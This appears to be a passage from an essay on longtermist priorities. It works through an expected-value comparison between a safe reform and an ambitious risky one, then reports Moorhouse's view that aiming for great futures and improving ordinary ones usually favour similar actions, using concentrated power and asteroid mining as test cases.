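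Suppose one reform would reliably raise the value of the future from 0.10 to 0.15, while a more ambitious one would raise it to 0.9 if it succeeded but lower it to 0.05 if it failed. The ambitious reform is better in expectation only if its chance of success is above about 12 per cent. Past utopians were often certain of success, and someone who mistakes a 5 per cent chance for a 20 per cent chance will choose the wrong reform and feel sure that the calculation supports her choice.

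Moorhouse was sympathetic. He said that nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future, and that asking whether an action makes one more likely is a rule of thumb for finding the highest expected value. He hopes that aiming for great futures and making ordinary ones slightly better will favour similar actions in practice, and gave the example that concentrated power looks bad for both. That seems right about concentrated power, but it is less clear that the two aims would agree on whether to let companies start mining asteroids. Someone trying to make ordinary futures slightly better might welcome the cheap metal, while someone aiming for the best future might want to wait until people have agreed who owns resources in space.
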